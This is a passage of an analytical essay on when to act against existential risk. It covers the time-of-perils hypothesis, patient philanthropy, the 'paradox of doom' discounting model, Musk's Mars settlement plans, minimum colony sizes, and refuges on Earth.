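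| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

The argument for acting now requires the period of high risk to be short and the risk afterwards to be very low. If the high risk lasts for twenty centuries, humanity will probably not survive to the end of it, so reducing the risk in one century makes little difference.

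Being in a time of perils is not by itself a reason to act in this century rather than in a later perilous one. Humanity has to survive every perilous century to reach safety, so its chance of reaching safety is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Reducing the risk by a tenth in the second century improves that product exactly as much as in the first. A lasting measure, such as a treaty, could help in both, which is a reason to adopt it early. Otherwise, the best time to act depends on when people can reduce the risk with the fewest resources.

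### Reasons to expect a safer age

A constant risk of 20% per century is a poor default assumption, because humanity could not have survived 2,000 centuries of it. If the risk is that high now, it rose recently and may change again. Thorstad thinks more powerful technology could raise it further, so he wants a reason to think it will instead fall by a factor of hundreds or more.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may grow in patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this short on detail and uses unity as a test case. If a country with 5% of the world's people cares only about its own citizens, joining a world government would multiply the number of people it tries to protect by twenty, which he considers far too little. For India or China, each with more than a sixth of the world's people, the factor would be less than six. But risk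 need not fall in proportion to effort. The campaign against smallpox ended natural outbreaks once countries cooperated, and an agreement that stopped an arms race might also remove most of a danger with moderate effort.

Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's argument about growth, in which richer societies spend more on safety, is probably the best one. His main doubt is that Aschenbrenner's model attributes the danger to consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. A system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it, so Ord considers research on such systems a bad idea. Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would end the perils soon, because it protects best against natural disasters, to which Ord attributes very little of the total risk.

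These doubts don't cover AI, which Thorstad sets aside. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanity faces the danger from superintelligence only once, if at all. Either nobody can build it, or people build it and survive or don't. In the previous section's terms, it is a transition risk, so much of the high risk estimated today would disappear after the transition.

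Eliminating the risk from AI would not be enough on its own. Subtracting AI's 10% from Ord's total of 17% leaves about 7%, and at a constant 7% per century the future is worth only about 13*v*. Safe AI would also have to protect humanity permanently from engineered diseases, wars and later inventions. The same reply suggests that a benign superintelligence with worldwide control might do so. But an authority able to suppress every danger forever could itself become the irreversible bad state that Ord's definition includes, so relying on it would require great confidence in whoever holds the power.

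Thorstad concedes in an online discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis can make reducing risk astronomically valuable. Suppose the perils last two centuries and the later risk is one in a billion per century. Cutting current risk by a tenth is then worth 16 million *v*, so a one-in-a-million chance of this scenario still contributes 16*v*. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, however, the same chance adds almost nothing. Thorstad presents his argument as one of several that each lower the estimated value by some orders of magnitude, not as a refutation on its own. Anyone reluctant to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits will want better evidence for the strong version than the fact that it is possible.

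### Patient philanthropy

If the same proportional cut in risk is worth as much next century as now, donors might do better to invest their money and let their successors spend it. The economist Philip Trammell has developed this idea under the name patient philanthropy. At 5% a year above inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill adds that if returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, a fund's share of the world economy grows sevenfold over the same period.

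A simple rule shows when waiting pays. Let *i* be the annual return, *h* the annual chance that the money becomes useless, and *g* the rate at which doing a given amount of good becomes more expensive. Investing for another year is better if

(1 + *i*)(1 − *h*) > 1 + *g*,

or roughly if *i* is greater than *h* + *g*. The money becomes useless if humanity dies out, a government confiscates it, or trustees abandon the donor's aims. The table shows how much good a fund would do on average after 200 years at a 5% return, compared with spending the money now.

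| Annual chance of losing everything | Cost of doing good stays the same | Cost rises by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17,300 times | 47 times |
| 1% | 2,300 times | 6 times |
| 2% | 300 times | 0.8 times |
| 5% | 0.6 times | 0.002 times |

At a 2% annual hazard rate, such a fund has less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years, so the 300-fold average comes from the rare cases in which it survives and becomes enormous. Extinction is probably a minor part of the danger, since the tournament experts' estimate of about 0.08% a year would reduce the 200-year average by only 15%. Confiscation, war and disloyal trustees are more serious threats.

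Whether to give now or later also depends on other donors. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) considers a patient donor who shares a cause with less patient ones. If the patient donor pays for something now, the others may spend less on it. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that in many circumstances patient donors would invest everything for a long time and leave current spending to the others. As their fund grows, however, each further dollar tends to do less good, and eventually the gain from waiting no longer outweighs the risk of loss.

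An exceptional opportunity can also justify spending immediately. If money does ten times as much good this year as it will later, a fund growing at 5% a year would take about 47 years to catch up, even if nothing goes wrong. This is why the hinge debate matters to donors. They also have to recognise the opportunity in time. Smallpox eradication was an extraordinarily good use of money in the 1970s, but MacAskill doubts that donors could have known this beforehand.

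*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If poor people received $10 billion and put it in an index fund earning 7% a year, it would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century. If they would rather spend it now, a donor who invests it for their descendants overrides their choice. The objection is persuasive for cash gifts, but it doesn't apply to preventing a catastrophe, because no recipient could save the money.

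MacAskill still recommends saving, but for years rather than centuries. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation from July 2026, he and Tom Davidson suggest that donors who expect transformative AI could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money. These donors would spend most of it while AI is transforming the world rather than beforehand.

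Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill's draft suggested giving about 5% of a large donor's present budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, recommends 30 to 50%. It expects philanthropic funding to grow even faster than investments in AI, partly because the donors who will care most about the subject already own such investments. If a donor's money grows tenfold while total funding grows twentyfold, and each dollar becomes a twentieth as useful, waiting halves the good the money does. MacAskill and Manifund agree that the decisive period may be near, but disagree about whether money or time will be scarcer when it comes. A donor who expects some laws and institutions to take years to build has reason to pay for those first.

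### The paradox of doom

Warnings that time is short could also make people less willing to invest in the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare two reasons for impatience: people expect to die, and humanity might die out. In each period of their model, a person faces a chance *m* of dying and humanity a chance *M* of extinction. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit one period away by

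(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*),

the chance of being alive to enjoy it. The two dangers count equally.

People who care as much about their descendants as about themselves discount less. If a birth replaces every death, *m* drops out, leaving 1 − *M*, because having children protects a family's future against the deaths of its members but not against extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider preferences shaped by natural selection. Because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes, replacing every death then only partly cancels *m*, while *M* still counts in full.

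Suppose a programme costs 50 now and brings a benefit of 100 in fifty years. If people in a stable population believe that the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the benefit is worth 95 today. At 1% it is worth 61, and at 3% only 22, so they would reject the programme. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who perceive a greater danger have less incentive to prevent it. They add that people may still support a measure if they believe it will lower the risk, because they can then expect a longer future.

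The exception applies to many important cases, since people usually support prevention because they expect it to work. If every year has equal value, the expected future in this model is worth 1/*M* years. Permanently halving the risk doubles that, which gains 1,000 years if *M* is 0.1% and 100 years if it is 1%. The incentive is smaller at the higher risk but still very large. As in Thorstad's model, saving the future is less valuable when it is likely to end soon anyway. The paradox is most convincing for projects that pay off slowly and don't reduce the risk themselves, such as a century of basic research.

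The effect is also probably too small to explain why governments neglect these risks. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which people discount the future by about 33% a year, and economic models that typically use about 5%. At 5%, a benefit fifty years away keeps 7.7% of its value. Adding the tournament experts' extinction risk of 0.08% a year lowers that to 7.4%. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether people become less patient when they hear warnings about extinction. If they do, despair or a wish to enjoy the time left may be a bigger cause than the arithmetic of discounting, and warnings with a credible plan should do less harm than warnings alone.

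## The argument for settling Mars soon

Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that the time for settling Mars may be short, and he has changed his plans for doing so several times. In 2015 he told GQ that people had a window of unknown length to build a self-sustaining base there "before something happens to drive the technology level on Earth below where it's possible". According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, he was mainly worried about a third world war. TechRadar's *Musk fears World War 3 could ruin a mission to Mars* adds that he thought such a war might produce a powerful movement against technology. He also pointed out that people had lost skills before, for instance after the Egyptians built the pyramids. His argument is the one with five premises, with a war as the event that closes the window.

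### What the settlement is for

In 2018, Musk hoped that settlers on Mars could bring civilisation back to Earth after a war and shorten the dark ages, Robinson reports in *Elon Musk wants to colonize Mars to prepare for World War III*. He denied that Mars was an escape hatch for the rich, saying the first settlers would face hardship and a good chance of dying. In May 2025 he told SpaceX's employees that a civilisation on more than one planet would probably last ten times as long, according to Gizmodo's *Musk Still Thinks Mars Is a Go for 2026*.

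SpaceX gave a different argument in May 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Pakaluk's *Read the Prospectus* quotes a passage in which the company calls reliance on one planet "a single point of failure" and mentions extinction-level events over periods of millions of years. That is a reason to settle another planet eventually, but there is little reason in it to hurry. If such an event happens once in a million years on average, waiting ten years adds a risk of about one in 100,000. The case for going soon depends on the nearer dangers that Musk described in 2015.

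### Why SpaceX put the Moon first

On 8 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which he thought might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania* quotes him explaining that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, but can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take six months to get there. SpaceX would therefore have 78 chances to try an improved design on the Moon for every chance on Mars. Musk put the Moon first because his priority was to secure the future of civilisation and "the Moon is faster", but he still intended to begin a Mars city in five to seven years.

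The Moon had always been the faster option, as The Space Review points out, so speed doesn't explain why Musk changed his mind in 2026. The American government wanted astronauts on the Moon by 2028. SpaceX had also just agreed to buy xAI, Musk's AI company, and he hoped that lunar factories would one day build satellites to run AI. Robert Zubrin, an engineer and prominent advocate of settling Mars, called the decision a huge mistake because the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city.

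In 2018, Musk preferred Mars because he thought a base there was more likely to survive than one on the Moon. A lunar city might be finished first and still fail to preserve humanity after a catastrophe on Earth. But it could be useful practice, because help would be only days away while builders learned how airlocks and recycling machinery wear out.

Musk's dates for Mars have also changed. The table includes both an August 2025 message in Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* and remarks that the Chinese news site TMTPost reported in July 2026.

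| When Musk spoke | What he expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | People on Mars in 2021 at the earliest | IBTimes UK |
| May 2025 | An even chance of a first launch at the end of 2026 | Gizmodo |
| August 2025 | First flight without people in about 3.5 years, and with people in about 5.5 | Aerospace America |
| February 2026 | Work on a Mars city begins in five to seven years | The Space Review |
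| July 2026 | People on Mars within five years, and thousands within 10 to 12 | TMTPost |

In 2015 the first people were at least six years from Mars. Eleven years later, they were still about five years away.

### Where the rocket stands in late 2026

SpaceX plans to use Starship, a rocket about 124 metres tall with two stages designed to be reused. Engadget's *How many SpaceX Starship rocket tests have failed?* (2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit in late September, on its 14th flight, and released 26 satellites before an engine failure ended the mission early. The next flight, on 13 November, also reached orbit. WSVN's *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion* reports that the first-stage booster fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. SpaceX had caught three earlier boosters at the launch tower, and it planned its first attempt to catch a spacecraft returning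 from orbit for the following day.

Like the lunar version, a Starship bound for Mars must refuel from several tankers in Earth orbit. In August 2025, Musk said that SpaceX aimed to demonstrate this refueling in 2026 (Wall, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship Mars rocket after Flight 10 success?*). Jones (2026) writes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that by October 2026 Starship still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could carry out full missions to the Moon or Mars.

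SpaceX's plans for the first Mars flight are hard to reconcile. In February Reuters cited a report that the company had told investors it would go to Mars later and was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027. But in July Musk spoke of sending the first supplies to both the Moon and Mars by the end of 2026. DW describes a plan for uncrewed Mars flights by 2030 and crewed ones a few years later.

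### Eight settlers or a million

Gott's plan for Mars was much smaller than Musk's. He thought eight people willing to stay and have children could found a colony, and could take frozen eggs and sperm to add genetic diversity. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had estimated that a closed colony in space needs 50 tonnes per person. Eight settlers would need 400 tonnes, and two crew ships and two emergency return vehicles would bring the total to 501 tonnes.

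Gott then estimated what rockets could deliver between 2006 and 2051. NASA was planning a heavy rocket, the Ares V, that could lift enough into orbit to land 26.6 tonnes on Mars. He allowed 11 years to develop it and assumed four launches every two years after that, making 68 launches in all:

68 × 26.6 ≈ 1,808 tonnes.

This is more than three times what his colony needs. As a check, he calculated that NASA had put 10,506 tonnes into orbit in the previous 45 years, enough to land 2,146 tonnes on Mars. The check overstates NASA's capacity, because it counts 77 tonnes for each of 115 space shuttle flights, and a shuttle could carry only about 25 tonnes of cargo.

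The American government cancelled the Ares V in 2010, and twenty of Gott's 45 years have passed. But his 501 tonnes would need only 19 of the 68 launches, or about ten years of flights. If Starship works as Musk hopes, it could deliver that cargo much faster. In May 2025 Musk proposed sending 500 landers to Mars in 2033, each carrying 300 tonnes, so two of them could carry everything on Gott's list.

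Transport is a much bigger problem for Musk's city of a million people, which would need 50 million tonnes of material at O'Neill's 50 tonnes per person. A fleet of 500 landers would deliver 150,000 tonnes at each launch opportunity, so delivering everything would take about 720 years. If the settlers made 90% of the material on Mars, the deliveries would take about 72 years, and if they made 99%, less than a decade. The size of the fleet therefore matters less than how soon the settlers can make things for themselves.

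### What "self-sustaining" requires

A Mars settlement that depends on supplies from Earth will die if shipments stop and its stocks run out. Suppose a town grows its own food and makes its own steel, but imports the electronic controllers for its air pumps. If a war stops the flights when the town has ten years of spares, it has about ten years to learn to make them. The critical date for Musk's argument is therefore when the town can make everything it needs to survive, which could be decades after the first landing.

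A large population does not guarantee self-sufficiency. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX will grant Musk a billion shares if the company reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony with at least a million inhabitants. As Fortune quotes it, the colony condition doesn't mention self-sufficiency, so a million people who still imported their medicines could satisfy it.

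In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that 110 people could survive without help from Earth. His method compares the working time settlers have with the time they need to maintain their food, energy, buildings and industry. Larger groups do better because many people can share one furnace or power plant.

A simplified version shows how sensitive such an estimate is. Suppose each settler can work *c* hours a week and needs *a* hours of work for things that nobody can share, while the shared equipment needs *b* hours in total. A group of *n* people can survive if

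*n* ≥ *b*/(*c* − *a*).

With invented values of 50 hours for *c*, 30 for *a* and 2,200 for *b*, the minimum is 110 people. It rises to 220 if *a* is 40, and to 1,100 if *a* is 48. If *a* is 50 or more, no group is large enough, because each newcomer uses up at least as much work as they contribute. Nobody has run a factory on Mars, so the true values are very uncertain.

Other population estimates concern different goals. In 2023 researchers at George Mason University simulated a Mars colony that received regular supplies and found that 22 people could keep it going. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining all of today's technology takes between 100 million and a billion people, because modern industry relies on so many specialists.

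| Estimate | People | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gott | 8 | Found a population that grows through births |
| George Mason University | 22 | Keep a colony running with supplies from Earth |
| Salotti | 110 | Survive without supplies, using fairly simple industry |
| Musk | 1 million | Sustain a city |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Maintain all of today's technology |

A settlement could manage without much of modern technology, so Stross's figure is probably too high for bare survival. But settlers could not revert to living like medieval villagers, because they would need machinery to breathe.

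Gott expected his eight settlers to have four children per couple, which would double the population about every 30 years. The colony would pass Salotti's minimum of 110 people after about 120 years and reach a million after about 500. Gott's own rule gives human spaceflight only a 35% chance of lasting another 120 years. His colony would therefore need many more immigrants, or an unusually self-sufficient group of eight, to be safe from the loss of funding he feared.

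### Which disasters Mars would escape

Even a fully self-sustaining town would escape only some of the disasters that could strike Earth.

| Disaster on Earth | Would a self-sustaining town escape? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Governments stop funding spaceflight | Yes | Whether the town is really self-sustaining |
| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Probably | The war might spread to Mars |
| Asteroid strike | Yes | Mars has asteroid strikes of its own |
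| Pandemic | Probably | A long silent infection, or a deliberate attack |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably | Contaminated cargo |
| Misaligned AI | Probably not | The system might have narrow aims or limited abilities |
| Permanent worldwide tyranny | Uncertain | The regime might already control Mars |

The journey to Mars, which takes at least six months, would act as a quarantine against most diseases, because infected travellers would fall ill or recover on the way. It would not stop a disease like HIV, which people can carry for years without symptoms. Smoke from burning cities could not reach Mars, but a settlement there would share most of the risk from misaligned AI.

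These differences matter for Musk's claim that a civilisation on more than one planet would last ten times as long. Suppose that disasters strike Earth and Mars independently, that each planet has a hazard rate *h*, and that nobody resettles a planet after a disaster. On average, the first disaster comes after 1/(2*h*) years and the second after another 1/*h*, so civilisation lasts 1.5/*h* years, only one and a half times as long as it would on one planet.

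The gain is much larger if survivors on one planet can resettle the other. If that takes *R* years on average, civilisation lasts

1.5 + 1/(2*hR*)

times as long as it would on one planet. For a tenfold gain with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, *R* has to be about 59 years. Musk's hope that Martians could revive Earth is therefore essential to his claim, and they would need spacecraft as well as a town that could keep them alive.

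Hazards that Earth and Mars share limit how much longer settling Mars could make civilisation last, regardless of how much resettlement takes place. Ord put existential risk this century at 17%, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points. If the danger continued at that level and an AI catastrophe would also destroy the Mars settlement, settling Mars would make civilisation last at most about 1.7 times as long. The limit would be higher if AI posed only a one-off transition risk, but then it would also matter less whether the settlement existed before or after the transition.

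### The case for waiting

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue that people don't yet know enough to found a settlement. Martian gravity is 38% of Earth's, and nobody knows whether women could have healthy pregnancies in it or whether children would grow normally. Martian soil contains toxic salts called perchlorates. The Weinersmiths favour decades of research followed by a large settlement, rather than a small outpost as soon as possible.

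Closed life support is another weakness. In 1991 eight people, the same number as in Gott's plan, moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of farms and wild habitats in Arizona. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after about 16 months the managers had to pump in more. A Mars colony would have no breathable air outside to draw on. The astronomer David Weintraub also considers survival harder than transport, according to VietNamNet's *Giấc mơ biến sao Hỏa thành Trái Đất thứ hai*. He thinks a Mars rocket need not be much larger than the one that carried astronauts to the Moon.

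To deal with radiation, one of the medical problems, Gott proposed that settlers live under ten metres of soil and spend fewer than 31 hours a week on the surface. He estimated that they would then have a life expectancy of about 71 years instead of 77, and thought the sacrifice worthwhile. His estimate doesn't cover pregnancy or the effects of low gravity.

Cost is also a reason to doubt Gott's schedule. Magrini (2026), in *Why living on Mars may be far harder than Elon Musk suggests*, estimates that each tonne landed on Mars requires about 20 tonnes at launch if the ship has to return. Gott's one-way plan needs only about five tonnes in orbit for each tonne landed. Keeping the settlers on Mars makes the mission cheaper, but then they can't all come home if life support fails.

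The science writer Adam Becker (2025), in *More Everything Forever*, objects that even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be a better place to live than Mars. He is probably right, since Earth would still have breathable air. But a habitable planet is of little use if everyone on it has died, so the comparison weakens the case for Mars only if some people survive on Earth. Some would probably survive a nuclear war, but perhaps not an engineered plague.

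The philosopher Konrad Szocik argued for waiting in a 2019 paper, *Should and Could Humans Go to Mars? Yes, but Not Now and Not in the Near Future*. Musk would reply that the near future may be the only chance. The break-even model partly supports Szocik, because preparation could greatly improve the settlement's prospects and an early town would not survive many of the events that could close the window. Before anyone settles on Mars, researchers could also breed mice at Martian gravity for several generations in a rotating laboratory in Earth orbit, and use a better version of Biosphere 2 to test whether eight people can live without outside air.

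Waiting is much less attractive if people stop building rockets in the meantime. Astrophysicist Paul Sutter, quoted in *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing* (Roytburg, 2026), compares Musk's schedule to announcing a camping trip without supplies or a working car. That is a good objection to leaving on Musk's schedule, but it is also a reason to start preparing.

### New dangers from settlement

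The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make humanity less safe. Like Ord, he worries that people who could move asteroids might aim them at Earth. Settlements might also become independent, rival states, with no authority above them to prevent a war. He adds that rockets have already increased the danger to civilisation because they can carry nuclear weapons between continents in half an hour.

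Advocates of settlement can reply that a town of a few thousand people, busy keeping itself alive, would pose little threat to Earth, and that people on Earth could learn to move asteroids without settling Mars. These replies are convincing for the first decades, but less so for a Mars with millions of inhabitants and its own heavy industry. Deudney's objection is hard to avoid completely, because the independence that would let Mars survive the loss of Earth would also leave Earth with little control over it. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing on rules for asteroids and weapons before the settlement became independent.

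Musk's plan is now also linked to AI, the danger Mars protects against least. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, and Roytburg reports that the AI business spent $7.7 billion on equipment in the first quarter of that year. SpaceX attributes $26.5 trillion of its estimated $28.5 trillion market to AI. Income from AI might pay for a Mars settlement, and settlers would need capable machines because messages from Earth arrive with a delay. But if xAI's work makes an AI disaster even slightly more likely, the added risk could outweigh the protection a Mars town would provide against rarer disasters.

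### The question of who is saved

Several critics ask whom a settlement would benefit. The anthropologist John Traphagan titled a 2019 article *Which Humanity Would Space Colonization Save?*, and Szocik has asked, "A refuge for whom?" James Schwartz and colleagues argued in 2021 that the direct beneficiaries would be the settlers and their descendants. If a catastrophe destroyed civilisation on Earth, the people there would die whether or not a town on Mars survived.

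In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) answers the question of whom settling Mars would save by saying that nobody would ask whom a lifeboat was for before asking whether it floats. He compares settlement to smallpox eradication, which in the 1970s mainly helped people in countries such as Bangladesh and Somalia, though nobody in Chicago asked which humanity it would save. He adds that an existential catastrophe would destroy all of humanity, so he finds it perverse to divide humanity into groups when discussing its rescue.

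The comparison with smallpox is only partly convincing. Eradication protects everyone from the disease, whereas a refuge protects only the people inside it. The fact that a catastrophe would kill everyone also doesn't mean that a refuge would save everyone. If a fire burns every book in a library, a copy of one book kept elsewhere saves only that book.

Ćirković has a better argument about milder disasters. If survivors on Earth returned to hunting and gathering, an advanced settlement could help all of them, as Musk suggested in 2018. Ćirković also argues that people benefit from achievements they take no part in, just as he enjoys the Bolshoi Ballet's performances though he will never dance with the company. Many people would similarly be glad to know that humanity will continue after they die, but that is a weaker reason to spend public money than saving their lives. It is therefore still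 fair to ask who pays for the refuge and who may enter it, even if it works.

### Refuges on Earth

A refuge on Earth might preserve humanity for much less money than a Mars settlement. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, 2015) considers shelters underground, under water and in space. A refuge has to be isolated enough to keep the disaster out, and if the disaster comes without warning, people must already be living inside. *Aquatic Refuges for Surviving a Global Catastrophe* (Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green, 2017) proposes adapting nuclear submarines, which can already stay submerged for months. Their crews could avoid a pandemic or radioactive fallout and come ashore later.

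Islands can shelter far more people. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranks countries by features such as isolation, resources and ability to feed themselves, and places Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. New Zealand already has five million people, farms, universities and breathable air, so it is closer to self-sufficiency than a Mars town is likely to be this century. It still imports fuel, medicines and most of its machinery, but its government could reduce that dependence with stockpiles and local factories.

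Refuges on Earth are also quicker to build, which matters if the window may close. If the risk of disaster is 1% a year, a shelter that takes five years to build has a 95% chance of being ready before the disaster, while a Mars town that takes sixty years to become self-sustaining has a 55% chance.

Nick Beckstead, who examined refuges in 2015, doubted that new ones would help much, because few disasters would kill everyone except the people in a refuge. Submarines, bunkers and remote communities already provide some protection. His objection applies at least as strongly to a Mars settlement, which would cost far more and add protection only if all of these failed.

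A Mars settlement would be a better refuge than a shelter on Earth if a disaster, perhaps mirror bacteria spreading through soil and crops, left Earth uninhabitable for longer than the shelter's supplies lasted. Even then, people in a sealed shelter on Earth would have normal gravity and abundant water, and they could filter the outside air instead of making their own. They would need much the same closed farms and recycling equipment as settlers on Mars, so engineers could test that equipment on Earth first and still build a Mars settlement later.
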